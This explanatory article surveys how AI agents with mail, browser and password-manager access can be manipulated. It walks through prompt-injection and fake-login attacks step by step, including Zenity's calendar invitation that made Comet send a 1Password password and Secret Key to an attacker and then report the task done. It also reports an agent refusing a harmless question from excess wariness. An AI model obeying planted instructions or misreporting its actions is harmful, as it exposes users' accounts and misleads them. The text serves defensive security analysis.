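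In October 2026, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues reported in *I-HITL* that manipulated agents with access to a user's email completed a password reset at least once with five of the ten language models tested.

Some defences helped in Wu and colleagues' controlled trials. A general warning to the model about planted instructions left the attack's success rate above 70%, while a system that limited the agent's tools according to its task reduced it to 27%. The researchers' own defence reduced it to zero by checking with the mail provider whether the reported fault existed, then checking whether the proposed action fitted the user's request. It works well partly because they designed it for this attack. If an attacker invented a pretext unrelated to the state of the mailbox, only the second check would apply.

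Asking the user to confirm would also limit the damage, but 57 of the 63 programs acted without doing so. The researchers notified 67 developers, and 22 acknowledged the problem. The vulnerabilities were still unfixed when the researchers published.

### Circle's wallet codes

Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, offers a cryptocurrency wallet that an AI agent can operate. The owner can cap how much the agent moves per transaction, day, week or month. The default cap is 100 USDC (about $100) a month. To change a cap, someone must enter a one-time code that Circle emails to the owner's login address.

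The cap limits what she can lose if the agent makes a mistake or comes under an attacker's control, so the agent shouldn't be able to raise it. But if the agent can read her mail, it can read the code too. Circle also sends the login code to the same address, so requiring both codes adds no protection against an agent that can read that mailbox.

Circle's documentation changed during 2026. On 11 May, its login instructions described the risk only in neutral terms, noting that an agent with access to the user's inbox "can authenticate on your behalf and perform all wallet operations". According to the preceding lines, the agent could operate the wallet only if it had access to the email address used to log in. A user in a hurry could have taken this as advice on how to set up the agent.

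On 22 September, Breckenridge and colleagues reported to Circle that an agent with email access could remove its own spending limit. By 23 October, Circle had added a prominent warning: "Never give an AI agent unrestricted access to your email account." Circle now explains that anyone who can read the inbox can log in to the wallet and change its spending limits, and it tells users to enter the code themselves.

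Between the two versions, Circle also lengthened login sessions from seven days to 28. An intruder who gets in with one stolen code can now stay logged in longer. But the owner has to fetch a login code only about once a month, so she has less reason to let the agent do it.

Breckenridge and colleagues think the warning is sensible but point out that it relies on the user to act on it. Circle still accepts an emailed code as approval for a higher limit and can't tell who read it. The agent might also reach the inbox through something the user has forgotten, such as a stored password or a browser still logged in to her mail.

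### Limiting what the agent can read

Someone who wants an agent's help with her mail has to give it some access, but she could try to keep reset links and one-time codes away from it. The limit has to cover every route to the mailbox. For example, a filter in a connected app won't keep them from the agent if it can also open webmail in her browser.

Hiding security messages would interfere least with the agent's work. The mail provider, or a program between the mailbox and the agent, would filter out codes and reset links. The user would have to enter codes herself, even for logins she had asked the agent to complete. The agent also couldn't alert her that someone had changed her password, unless the filter let such notices through with their links removed.

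Reset messages are hard for a filter to recognise because services write them in many formats and languages. Suppose the filter recognises reset messages from 95% of services and the customer has 80 accounts that can be reset by email alone. Four accounts then remain open to attack. An attacker can request resets at all 80, so he doesn't need to know which four the filter misses. Li and colleagues propose that the mail provider demand a further check before opening reset emails. Their proposal has the same weakness, since the provider must first recognise those emails.

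A separate address for recovery avoids the problem of recognition. The customer opens a second mailbox, never connects the agent to it, and gives its address to important services. An alias that delivers to the first mailbox doesn't work, because the agent could still read the messages there. In the previous section's example, an agent that could read mail and texts could open the shop, the password manager and the bank. If the shop and the password manager sent their recovery messages to the second mailbox, the agent could open none of the three accounts.

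This works only if the agent can't get into the second mailbox. An agent that reads texts can get in if a texted code is enough to recover the mailbox, and an agent that reads only mail can get in if the recovery address is the first mailbox. The customer also has to change her address at each service, and she will probably forget some accounts. Services that keep only one address per customer will send receipts and delivery notices to the second mailbox too, where the agent can't help with them. If she rarely opens that mailbox, she may not see a warning for days. Moving only a few accounts, starting with the password manager, would give her most of the benefit for much less work.

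She could also give the agent its own inbox and forward the messages she wants it to handle. A stranger who wrote to the agent there could still mislead it, but he would find only what she had forwarded. But the agent couldn't search her old mail or sort new messages as they arrived, which is much of what people want from an email assistant. If she set up a rule to forward everything, the agent would get the reset links too. She also shouldn't open accounts with the agent's address, because whoever controls the agent could then reset their passwords. If she registered a Circle wallet to that address, the agent would receive the codes that are supposed to restrain it.

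If the agent can read mail only from the customer's colleagues, family and airline, it won't see most reset messages. Unlike the other remedies, this limit also keeps it from seeing email from unknown attackers. The attack that Wu and colleagues studied would fail at the start unless the attacker's email came from an approved sender's account or an approved sender forwarded it.

However, the agent would miss every message from a new sender, including a potential client or a new doctor. The customer would have to keep the list up to date, and the provider would have to verify that each message came from the address it displayed. If the provider doesn't offer such a limit, a separate program would have to read everything and pass on only the approved messages, which would make that program another way into her accounts.

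A list of approved senders also can't separate different kinds of messages from the same company. If the customer approves the shop so that the agent can track her parcels, the agent may also receive the shop's reset links. She can prevent this by combining the list with a second address, if the shop lets her use one address for deliveries and another for recovery. If it doesn't, she has to choose between getting help with her parcels and keeping the agent out of her account.

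## Fake login pages aimed at agents

Even an agent that can't see reset links can compromise an account by typing the account's password into a fake website. Criminals have long built such sites to collect people's passwords, and they can build them for agents too.

Suppose the customer asks her agent to compare prices for a coffee machine, and a page displays a message that visitors must log in to continue. The agent has to decide whether the task needs a login, since shops usually show their prices to everyone. If it does, the agent has to make sure the site belongs to the company named on the page. It also has to choose which details to enter, because a shop needs her password but not her passport number. A mistake in any of these decisions can expose her account.

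### How agents differ from people

Phishing often tricks people with a familiar logo and pressure to act quickly. Pressure seems to affect agents less. In *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam* (2026), Roy, Halder and colleagues sent agents using four language models to 91 fake websites, most in pairs that differed in a single feature. Countdown timers and other signs of urgency had no clear effect on how often the agents gave away sensitive data.

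A careful person can also check the web address. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) points out that browsers display the address on the assumption that a person sees each page, which is not true when an agent controls the browser. An agent can read the address too, but Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026), in *CredLeakBench*, found that agents rarely checked it unless prompted. The agents treated a link from the user or an email as already approved.

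An agent may enter a user's data on a fake page even when it spots the fraud. Roy and colleagues told some agents to stop before each submission and consider whether the site was safe. When these agents called a site suspicious, they still gave it critical data, such as a password or card number, in 35.9% of sessions. In a test that Meller (2026) describes in *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed*, Claude Opus 4.6 typed a user's password into a fake Microsoft 365 page and only then explained that the address was a lookalike.

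### LoginTrap

*LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who copies a real web page and adds a false demand to log in. The attacker controls the copy, a pop-up on it, and the login page that the pop-up's button opens. He doesn't know what the user asked for, which model or program the agent uses, or what safety instructions it has, and he can't see its reasoning. The same page therefore has to work on any agent that visits it. The pop-up has a close button, so an agent can dismiss it and continue its task.

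To write each pop-up, a language model summarised the page and drafted a reason a visitor would need to log in. Two other models predicted whether an agent would click, and the system revised drafts that failed. Only the login page asked for private data.

The researchers copied 80 pages from travel, shopping, entertainment, information and service sites. They paired the copies with 1,175 ordinary tasks, such as finding or comparing information, and gave the agent invented sensitive details as background to each task. An attack succeeded only if the agent entered some of these details in the fake form.

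The researchers first tested GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 in Browser Use, an open-source program that lets a model operate a browser. On average, the agents clicked the fake login button in 93% of tasks and entered sensitive details in 86%. Gemini and Claude were the most likely to continue to the form after clicking. GPT-4o and DeepSeek more often left the form incomplete, stopped early or returned to the original task. The researchers suggest that models better at finishing tasks may leak more for that reason. But each run allowed only five steps, so some of the gap may be due to slowness rather than caution.

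The researchers then compared three agent designs, all using GPT-4o. In Browser Use, the model chooses each browser action directly, while LiteWebAgent has it describe an action first and then finds the matching button or field. Skyvern has separate components for planning, acting and checking progress. The attack's success rate averaged 79% and ranged from 68% to 89% across the designs. Skyvern's progress checks helped little, perhaps because a completed login counts as progress once the plan includes logging in.

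With Browser Use, the attack succeeded against every model at least once in nine attempts on each of the 80 pages. This adds little to the averages, because an attack that worked only 30% of the time would still succeed at least once in nine independent attempts on about 96% of pages (1 − 0.7⁹ ≈ 0.96).

Guo and colleagues also tested defences in the user's instructions, the agent's standing instructions and a layer that supervised the agent's actions. These reduced the leaks but didn't eliminate them. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) had earlier reported similar weaknesses with other pretexts. On realistic pages, those attacks succeeded in more than 70% of runs, excluding those in which the agent couldn't operate the page.

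The LoginTrap figures apply to agents that hold secrets as readable text and can type them without asking. Many products don't work that way. Anthropic, for example, prohibits Claude in Chrome from entering sensitive data. An agent with no credentials can't give them away, but it might stop at the fake page and ask its user to log in, and the user could then enter the credentials there. The test also began with the agent already heading for the copied page, whereas a real attacker would have to lure it there. The researchers hosted the pages on their own machines, so the results provide little evidence about whether a strange web address would have deterred the agents.

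### Newer models

Two later studies of newer models reached very different figures. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 363 scam websites that victims and authorities had reported, and ran six models on them. Depending on the model, agents fell for 4% to 10% of the sites designed to steal credentials, but they went ahead in 28% of payment scams. When the user's instructions included a password, code or recovery phrase, no agent submitted it.

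A month earlier, Ahmed and colleagues' *CredLeakBench* tested agents whose users gave them a link and asked them to log in. When the link led to a fake page, the agents gave away account details in 20% of runs with Claude Sonnet 5 and 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model. GPT-5.6 Luna, tested in both studies, leaked details in 50% of these runs but fell for only 6% of ScamWorld's credential scams, so newer models alone can't explain ScamWorld's low figures. Every ScamWorld site showed a sign of fraud before the agent's last step, while in most *CredLeakBench* cases the only sign was the address, which the user had already vouched for.

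An agent can also look safe because it does very little. When Claude Opus 4.8 sorted an inbox without being asked to log in anywhere, it leaked details in 2% of phishing cases but failed to act on 88% of the genuine requests. When the user asked for a login, those rates were 31% and 7%. In a further test, agents had to ignore a phishing link and reach the real site another way to deal with a real bill or account problem. The best model managed this 28% of the time.

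Giving the agent the official address and telling it to compare that with the page's address worked better. GPT-5-mini's leaks fell from 72% to 22%, and it also completed more genuine logins. Claude Opus 4.8's leaks fell from 47% to 12%. A similar share of the fake pages, one in eight, used the correct site name over an unencrypted connection, which someone else on the network could read or alter. Agents usually accepted these pages even after comparing the names, so they probably account for most of the remaining leaks.

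Giving agents general advice has had mixed results. Meller's team gave eight models a 1,200-word guide to spotting threats, and critical failures fell from 287 to 10. However, 1Password wrote both the guide and the test. Roy and colleagues told agents to stop and think, which reduced the share of sessions that leaked critical data only from 73% to 49%. A user can't know in advance how well her agent will follow such advice on a page designed to defeat it.

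### Secrets given away without a fake login page

An agent can enter the wrong details in a form even when nobody is attacking it. *Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) describes Okta's tests of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, browse the web and run commands. The testers built a website for an imaginary pie business, with a form asking for an email address and other routine customer details, and told the agent to fill it in. The agent put its whole store of credentials, including passwords and a GitHub access token, in the email field.

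That agent used dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model without the usual safety training, so the result is weak evidence about mainstream assistants. But OpenClaw also gave away secrets when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In this test, an attacker had taken over the Telegram account the user used to control her agent. He asked the agent to display an OAuth token on the computer's screen rather than in the chat, supposedly for security, and it agreed. He then reset the agent so that it forgot what was on the screen, and asked for a screenshot, which it sent.

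In another test the agent supplied a refresh token, the longer-lived secret that obtains new access tokens, and immediately warned that the user should revoke it. Models built on Claude often refused suspicious requests, and one agent became so wary that it wouldn't explain how it stored a session token, even though that method was public. Okta sells products for managing logins and agents' access, and the article advertises one of them. Kirk and Daly also describe individual tests without saying how often each result occurred, so the article shows that these failures can happen but not how common they are.

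The security company LayerX found a way to trick an agent into handing over credentials from a website where its user was already logged in. LayerX named the technique BioShocking, after a video game whose hero is brainwashed. The user asks her agent to solve a puzzle on a malicious page, and the puzzle rewards wrong answers such as 2 + 2 = 5. Once the agent has accepted these rules, the page sends it to another address to copy some text. That address redirects to the user's work GitHub repository, where the agent copies login details from a file and then enters them in the puzzle.

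All six products that LayerX tested did this: ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Anthropic's Chrome extension. The test was controlled, and the file was plain text. LayerX argues that the game persuaded the agents that their actions had no real consequences, but it doesn't describe testing the same instructions without a game, and the agents might have obeyed those too.

LayerX reported the problem to Anthropic in January 2026 and to the other companies in October 2025. According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed its product, Anthropic's patch failed, Perplexity closed or ignored the report, and the other three companies did not respond. Android Authority's *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (2026) reported on 30 June that most of the companies had still not fixed the problem.

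### Releasing a password only at the right address

A more dependable defence is to have software outside the model decide where a password can be entered. The software stores each password with the address of its website and enters it only if the current page has that address. The model can request a login but never receives the password. A pop-up like those in LoginTrap might still lead the model to request a login, but the software wouldn't enter the password because the copied page has a different address from the real one.

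Browser Use, the program in the LoginTrap tests, can check which site would receive a secret before typing it. The model is given only the secret's name, such as "password", and requests it by that name. The program then gets the address from the browser, since a malicious page could report a false one. It checks the particular frame that would receive the typing, and types nothing if it can't establish which site that frame belongs to. LoginTrap put the secrets in the task's background text, where this check couldn't protect them.

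Before filling in a password, the software must check the site's host, encryption, and security certificate. Six of the eight kinds of fake page in *CredLeakBench* came from the wrong host, so comparing hosts would stop them. The seventh kind had the right host but was unencrypted, so the stored address must also specify an encrypted connection. For the eighth, the host and address looked correct but the browser warned that the site's security certificate was invalid, so the software must also refuse to fill in a password after such a warning.

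Password managers have long done this matching for people, and NIST requires services to allow their use. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes passkeys, quotes NIST's draft definition of phishing resistance as protection "without reliance on the vigilance of the subscriber". Matching brings passwords closer to that standard, but anyone who has a copy of a password can still type it on another site, including an agent that knows it from an old conversation or an unencrypted settings file. A passkey avoids this weakness because its signature works only at the genuine site.

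The stored address also has to be correct. If the agent can edit it, an attacker can try to persuade the agent to add the attacker's site. Some legitimate shops display payment fields that belong to another company. For these, Browser Use tells developers to add the exact address of the fields, not the payment company's whole domain. Card numbers are harder to protect than passwords because a customer may use the same card at hundreds of shops, whereas a password belongs to one service. Some of those shops will be new to the customer, and a stored address can't be used to determine whether a new shop is honest.

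Address matching also does not help when the harmful request appears on the genuine site. Suppose a seller on a shopping site sends a customer a message saying that her order will be cancelled unless she changes her account's email address to one he supplies. Her agent logs in to read her messages, and the software correctly releases the password. If the agent obeys the seller and the shop accepts the change, he can request a password reset link and take over the account. The software would not detect this, because the agent did everything at the right address.

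In the BioShocking test, the agent didn't need a password because the user was already logged in to GitHub. LayerX recommends that agents ask before reading data from a logged-in account, and that users be able to limit what an agent may do during a task. An agent solving a puzzle would then have no access to the repository. In the shopping example, the agent would be able to read the seller's message but not change the email address without the customer's approval.

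## Password managers and logging in without seeing the password

The software that releases a password only at the right address is usually a password manager, and many people keep more than passwords in it. A manager can generate one-time codes in place of a phone app, using a stored secret key called the seed. People save recovery codes there too. If the customer keeps all three for her bank, anyone who opens the manager has her password, her second factor and a way to regain access if she loses either. A bank that asks for a password and a code assumes that a thief would have to steal them from two different places, which is not true when the manager holds both.

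Encryption protects these secrets while the manager is locked. But most people leave it unlocked for hours to avoid retyping the master password, and meanwhile its browser extension fills in logins on request. An agent in the same browser can make those requests too. In the earlier worked example, opening the manager required either the master password or access to both mail and texts. An unlocked extension adds another way in that requires only control of the browser.

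### How Comet gave away a 1Password account

In September 2025, 1Password (2025) announced a partnership with Perplexity that brought its extension to Comet and promised "safer, seamless browsing". Zenity, a company that sells security software for AI agents, then tested whether planted text could make Comet open a user's vault, 1Password's name for a store of saved secrets. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes the attack, which depended on four conditions:

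- The user had installed the 1Password extension in Comet and unlocked it. In Zenity's tests it stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default.
- The extension's automatic sign-in was on, which was also the default. This setting logs an unlocked browser in to 1Password's website, where users view and manage their vaults.
- The attacker had sent the user a calendar invitation.
- The user asked Comet to deal with the invitation.

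The invitation opened with ordinary meeting details and placed the attacker's instructions much further down, where few people would look. Comet followed the instructions to 1Password's website, and the extension signed it in. The agent searched for a saved login, revealed the password and sent it to the attacker with the username. It then told the user that it had finished with the calendar.

In a second version, the attacker gained control of the whole 1Password account. To log in on a new device, a user needs both the master password and a Secret Key, a code that her device generates and that 1Password cannot recover. This stops a thief who has only the password. But the agent was already logged in. It went to the account settings and began changing the master password. The extension filled in the current password, and the agent set a new one that the attacker had chosen. 1Password then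 offered a new copy of the user's Emergency Kit, a document that contains the Secret Key. The agent sent the key and the account's email address to the attacker, who could then log in from his own computer.

Address matching didn't help, because the agent was on 1Password's real website. Asking for the current password didn't help either, because the password manager supplied it.

According to Zenity, a second factor on the 1Password account would have kept the attacker from logging in, even with the new password and the Secret Key. The user would have to keep the second factor outside the vault, since an agent with access to the vault could read a code stored there. A second factor also wouldn't have stopped the first version of the attack, in which the agent copied out saved logins. Zenity showed that the attack was possible but gave no success rate.

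Zenity reported the problem to both companies on 3 November 2025. Three weeks later, 1Password concluded that it was not a vulnerability in its product. According to *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension* (Hall and Sen, 2026), the company reasoned that the agent had bypassed no security control and had done only what a signed-in user could do. Hall and Sen also noted that the extension has no command for exporting a whole vault. That slows an agent copying logins one at a time, but not an attacker who has taken over the account and can open the vault directly.

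1Password nevertheless let users turn off automatic sign-in and require the extension to ask before filling in a login. Zenity found that the two settings together would have prevented the attack. In February 2026, Perplexity improved its detection of planted instructions, made Comet ask for confirmation more often before sensitive actions, and let users bar the agent from particular websites. Zenity thinks barring websites is the strongest of these three changes because it works regardless of what the agent has read.

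When Zenity (2026) published the findings on 3 March, automatic sign-in and the long unlock period were still the defaults, and Comet users had to add each blocked site by hand. As 1Password correctly says, nobody broke its encryption or its login. But the company chose the defaults that let an unlocked browser into the vault without asking the user, and most users never change defaults.

### How a brokered login works

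In a brokered login, the password manager logs in for the agent, which is safer than giving the agent access to the manager. The agent asks for access to a site, the user or a policy approves, and a separate program fills in the secret. The model is told only whether the login worked. SiliconANGLE's *1Password brings secure credential access to Anthropic’s Claude* (2026) reports that one such product, 1Password for Claude, launched on 16 July 2026. Before that, users generally had to paste passwords into the conversation or stop and log in by hand.

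1Password describes the process in its security documentation:

1. The user pairs Anthropic's desktop app with 1Password's, once. 1Password checks the app's digital signature to confirm that Anthropic published it.
2. Each new agent session receives its own cryptographic keys, so one session cannot use logins that the user approved for another.
3. At a login page, the agent sends 1Password a request with the name of the site and, if it likes, a short reason. 1Password treats this text as untrusted and uses it only to look for matching logins and to show the user what the agent wants.
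4. The user approves the request in 1Password's desktop app, chooses a different login or refuses.
5. The desktop app sends the approved login, encrypted, to the 1Password extension in the browser.
6. The agent stops reading the page. The extension checks that the page's address matches the saved one, fills in the password and any one-time code, and submits the form. If the submission fails, it clears the fields.
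7. The agent learns whether the login succeeded and starts reading the page again.

The agent can see the title, username and website of each login the user has approved, but not the password. An approval lasts until the agent finishes its task, the browser closes or nine hours pass. Nine hours is longer than the extension stayed unlocked in Zenity's tests. But the approval covers only the logins the user picked, whereas the unlocked extension exposed the whole vault.

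The approval prompt appears outside the browser, so an agent that controls only web pages cannot click on it. According to The Next Web's *1Password lets Claude log you into websites without ever seeing your passwords*, approval is biometric, so even an agent that could click anywhere on the screen would still need the user's fingerprint or face.

1Password also removes its buttons and suggestions from any tab an agent is controlling. If this works as described, an agent like the one in the Comet attack could no longer use the extension to enter the vault. The change may not help a user who has already logged in to 1Password's website, because the browser then has a session cookie whether or not the extension shows any buttons.

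On 22 October 2026, 1Password announced a broader version, 1Password for Agents. Its partners include the makers of Claude Duet, ChatGPT Work and Dots, Meta's personal agent Muse, and Grok Bot. The user approves each request on her own device. At launch, the integrations for Muse and Grok Bot were days away from general release, and the others had a waiting list. 1Password says the frequency of approval requests may vary by integration, so other products may ask more or less often than Claude does.

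Many of these agents run on remote computers, which makes the design harder. With 1Password for Claude, the password leaves the user's Mac only to go to the website. A remote browser, however, can't fill in a form unless the password reaches the remote machine, and 1Password's announcement did not describe how it protects the password on the way there.

Browserbase, a company that runs cloud browsers for AI agents, had already adopted a version of brokered login. SiliconANGLE's *1Password tackles AI credential risks with new Secure Agentic Autofill integration* (2025) reported that developers could connect a 1Password vault to Browserbase from 8 October that year. According to the companies' announcement on Business Wire, the system picks the right login for each website and fills in passwords and one-time codes when the agent needs them, without showing them to the model or recording them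 in Browserbase's logs. OpenAI's cloud browser does something similar with a separate login form instead of a password manager.

All of this comes from companies describing their own products. 1Password's documentation is more credible than an advertisement because it is unusually specific and lists risks that the design accepts. But neither it nor the October announcement includes results from an outside test. A tester could check, for example, whether the agent stops reading the page while the password is on it, and whether a website can keep the password visible after the form is submitted.

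### Testing whether a secret stays hidden

A related design, for programs rather than web pages, has had a small test. Programs often log in to each other's services with an API key, a secret that goes out with every request. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, divide the exposure of such a key into five stages:

1. **Introduction:** someone puts the key where the agent can read it, such as a chat message or a settings file.
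2. **Propagation:** the system copies it into the conversation history, logs, the agent's memory and the code it writes.
3. **Trigger:** planted instructions or an ordinary mistake lead the agent to reveal or misuse it.
4. **Execution:** the key's permissions allow the harmful action, such as deleting or publishing data.
5. **Persistence:** anyone with a copy can go on using the key elsewhere, long after the conversation has ended.

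If the model never receives the key, the first two stages can't happen. Once it does, every copy is hard to find and delete. *OpenAI's Fotis Chantzis on why identity protocols weren't designed for agents* (Fowler, 2026) describes an interview in which OpenAI's head of agent security called it "essentially game over" once a credential enters the model's context, the text it is working from. The fourth stage can still happen, because an agent that has never seen a key can send the broker a request to use it for something destructive.

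Kenney and his co-authors tested Corvic Security Vault, a product of their employer, Corvic AI. An agent using it writes a program that names a service, such as GitHub. The vault adds the key to the program's request as it goes out, but only if the request is going to that service's address. Whoever sets up the connection decides in advance which service the agent may use, and no person approves each request.

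The researchers ran two experiments on 27 September 2026, one with a connection to GitHub and the other with a connection to FRED, a source of US economic data. They wrote down the expected result of each check before running it. One check required a request to GitHub to succeed, because a system with no internet access would have passed all the others. They then looked for the key in places the agent's program could read, including 20 environment variables (settings that a program receives when it starts) and 12 files where developers commonly keep secrets. They also sent requests to three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, and to OpenAI's programming interface, which had no connection set up and should have received no key.

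All 16 security checks came out as expected. GitHub accepted the request even though the program contained no key, the three websites returned no trace of a key, and OpenAI's interface refused the request because it contained no key. The FRED request failed because the connection put the key in the wrong part of the message, which the researchers recorded as a set-up fault, separately from the 16 checks. So only the GitHub experiment shows a key that was both working and hidden.

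This is modest evidence. The researchers made few checks and did not repeat them to see whether the results varied. They did not test the vault against a manipulated agent. They also did not test browser tools, so their results provide little evidence about brokered logins on web pages, where the password must briefly appear in the form.

They also scored eight threats before and after adding a vault, multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from one to five. The score for pasting a key into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, while prompt injection fell from 25 to 12 and connections with excessive permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' judgments, not measurements, but the small drop for excessive permissions makes sense because hiding a key doesn't limit what it can be used to do.

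When a secret has to be in the model's context, a monitor might detect it leaking. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, combine three monitors. The first examines the model's internal activity for signs that it is about to use a credential, before it writes anything. The second plants fake credentials and raises an alarm if one appears in the output. The third adds up small leaks over a conversation, in case an attacker extracts a password one character at a time. On single prompts, the combined system caught 94% of attacks and raised false alarms on 1.8% of harmless ones. The third monitor caught 90% of conversations with slow leaks, compared with 12% for the best monitor that judged each reply separately.

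The authors call these results preliminary. They wrote the 50 test conversations themselves, and the first monitor needs access to the model's internals, which companies that sell closed models don't provide. The prototype also doesn't examine the commands an agent sends to its tools. That is a serious gap for a browser agent, which would use such a command to type a password into a fake login page.

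### What a logged-in agent can still do

If the agent never sees the password, an attacker who manipulates the agent can't extract it, try it on other websites or log in with it later, and the user doesn't have to change it after the agent misbehaves. But a brokered login still gives the agent a session, in which it can do most of what the user could do. 1Password lists this among the risks it accepts. Its guarantees cover the password until login, after which the user depends on the safeguards of the agent's maker.

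The seller in the previous section, who persuades an agent to change a shop account's email address to his own, could therefore still take over the account without learning the old password. Some services require another check before such a change, but if that check is only the current password, a broker that lets one approval cover the whole session could supply it again.

A broker like Corvic's adds the key to every request, so it can inspect each one and refuse those that its rules forbid, as Kenney and colleagues recommend. A password manager can't do this because it takes part only in the login. After that, the website gives the browser a cookie, and the agent's later requests don't pass through the manager.

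| Possible harm | Agent knows the password | Manager fills in the password | Broker adds the secret to every request |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent types the secret into a fake site | Yes | No, if the manager matches addresses | No, if the broker matches addresses |
| An attacker uses the secret later from his own computer | Yes | Not unless the website leaks it | Not unless the service leaks it |
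| The agent changes the recovery email address on the real site | Yes | Yes | Only if the broker's rules allow that request |

Some attacks on accounts involve no saved password. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Zenity presented attacks on five browser agents, which Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* lists as Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Microsoft's Copilot in Edge. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* is the original account of the attack on Anthropic's extension. A user asked Claude to summarise her recent emails, one of which contained hidden instructions. The attackers obtained the contents of her Gmail inbox, access to every file in her Google Drive, and control of her Slack, X and Claude.ai accounts. They took over those three accounts using login and reset messages sent to her inbox, so a password manager that hid all her passwords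 would not have stopped them.

Zenity reported the underlying weakness to Anthropic on 27 December 2025 and the account takeovers on 12 January 2026. On 27 January, Anthropic closed the first report as "informative" and told Zenity that the second did not qualify for its vulnerability disclosure programme. Zenity wrote in its August account that the weaknesses remained. It gave no success rate, so its findings don't contradict the low rate Anthropic found in its own tests. According to Zenity, some of the other companies patched their products quickly, while others regarded the behaviour as intended.

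Stav Cohen, who leads Zenity's research on AI agents, advises people to assume that someone will hijack their agent. Notebookcheck offers a more practical version of this advice, which is not to log in to a main mailbox with an AI browser. Brokered login could undermine such caution. Because it makes logging an agent in easier and apparently safer, people may give their agents access to more accounts than they would if they had to hand over each password.

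1Password's suggested uses include giving an agent access to Google so that it can add exams to a student's calendar. A Google login usually opens the student's mail as well, so the agent could get into most of her other accounts without seeing her Google password. An OAuth grant limited to her calendar would avoid this.

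## OAuth grants and other access that outlasts a password change

An OAuth grant limited to a calendar keeps an agent out of its user's mail, but it also creates another way into her account. An intruder who steals the agent's tokens, or tricks the user into approving a grant for his own program, could still have access after she changes her password and thinks she has locked him out.

### How a calendar grant works

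Suppose a user wants an agent to read her calendar and remind her of appointments. The agent's maker has already registered its program with the calendar provider, which gave the program an identifier. If the program runs on the maker's own servers, it usually has a client secret too, which works like a password for the program. The most common way to set up the grant is the authorisation code flow:

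1. The program makes up a long random string, called the verifier, and keeps it. It sends the user's browser to the provider with its identifier, the scope it wants, a return address and a hash of the verifier. A hash is a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the verifier but practically impossible to reverse.
2. The provider asks the user to log in, if she hasn't already, and shows her a consent screen with the program's name and the scope.
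3. If she agrees, the provider sends her browser to the return address with an authorisation code, which works once and soon expires.
4. The program sends the code and the verifier directly to the provider.
5. The provider hashes the verifier and compares the result with the hash from step 1. If they match, it issues an access token and usually a refresh token.
6. The program sends the access token with every request to read the calendar. When that token expires, the program uses the refresh token to get a new one, without asking the user.

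The verifier and its hash are part of PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), an extension to OAuth. PKCE protects the authorisation code, which passes through the browser and could leak to another app on the same phone. A thief who copies the code can't exchange it for tokens without the verifier. PKCE doesn't protect the tokens after the provider issues them, or establish whether the program requesting access is trustworthy.

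Agents often use the same flow to connect to tools. The Model Context Protocol (2025) is an open standard for connecting AI programs to outside tools and data. Under it, the agent's program acts as the OAuth client, and the tool's server accepts the program's access tokens. The standard makes this authorisation optional.

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, like the emailed codes that Saxe compared to concert tickets. The calendar service checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and covers the request. It doesn't require a password or second factor, because the user provided those in step 2. Someone who copies the token can therefore read the calendar from their own computer.

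A stolen refresh token is more useful to a thief because it lasts longer. Microsoft sets a default lifetime of 90 days, or 24 hours for programs that run entirely inside a web page. Each use produces a new refresh token, but Microsoft doesn't cancel the old one, so a thief and the real program can both keep renewing their access. If the program runs on a company's servers, a thief normally needs its client secret as well, but someone who has broken into those servers may find both.

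### What a password change cancels

Whether changing a Google password cancels a program's OAuth tokens depends on the access the user granted. According to Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, the change cancels the access and refresh tokens of programs that can read the user's mail, except those built on Apps Script, Google's tool for automating its own products. A mail program already connected through the older IMAP protocol can stay connected until its access token expires, usually within an hour.

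Google's *Increased account security via OAuth 2.0 token revocation* explains that when the company introduced the rule, it limited it to mail to avoid disrupting users and confusing administrators. A program with several permissions loses its access after a password change if at least one of them covers mail. The rule doesn't cover a grant for the calendar alone, so a cautious user who gave her agent access only to her calendar has to withdraw that grant herself.

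At Microsoft, whether a program keeps its access after a password change depends on where the program runs, how the user logged in and who changes the password. The table covers refresh tokens in organisations that use Entra ID, Microsoft's login system.

| Where the refresh token is | The user changes or resets her own password | An administrator resets it in the Entra admin center | The user or an administrator revokes all her refresh tokens |
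|---|---|---|---|
| On her device, after a login with a password | Cancelled | Cancelled | Cancelled |
| On her device, after a login without a password | Still works | Cancelled | Cancelled |
| On a company's server | Still works | Cancelled | Cancelled |

An assistant that works while its user's laptop is shut normally keeps its tokens on its maker's servers, so it belongs in the bottom row. It keeps its access when the user changes her password, and also when an administrator resets the password in Microsoft's Azure portal instead of the Entra admin center.

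Microsoft can also cancel access tokens before they expire, with a feature called Continuous Access Evaluation. A password change is one of the events that trigger it, according to *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), an article on Insinuator, the blog of the German security company ERNW. For a white paper of the same title (2026), ERNW obtained tokens for 740 of Microsoft's own services and found that only 33 supported the feature. Teams and SharePoint rejected a revoked token within about 10 to 30 seconds, while Exchange, which handles mail, typically took about five minutes. Early rejection may also do no more than interrupt a program whose refresh token still works, since the program can ask for a new access token.

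### Approving a malicious program

Instead of stealing tokens, an attacker can trick the user into granting them. In consent phishing, he registers a program with the provider under a harmless name such as "Calendar Helper" and sends people a link to its consent screen. Because the screen is on the provider's real website, a password manager will fill in the password and a passkey will work. If the user agrees, the provider sends the tokens to the attacker's program.

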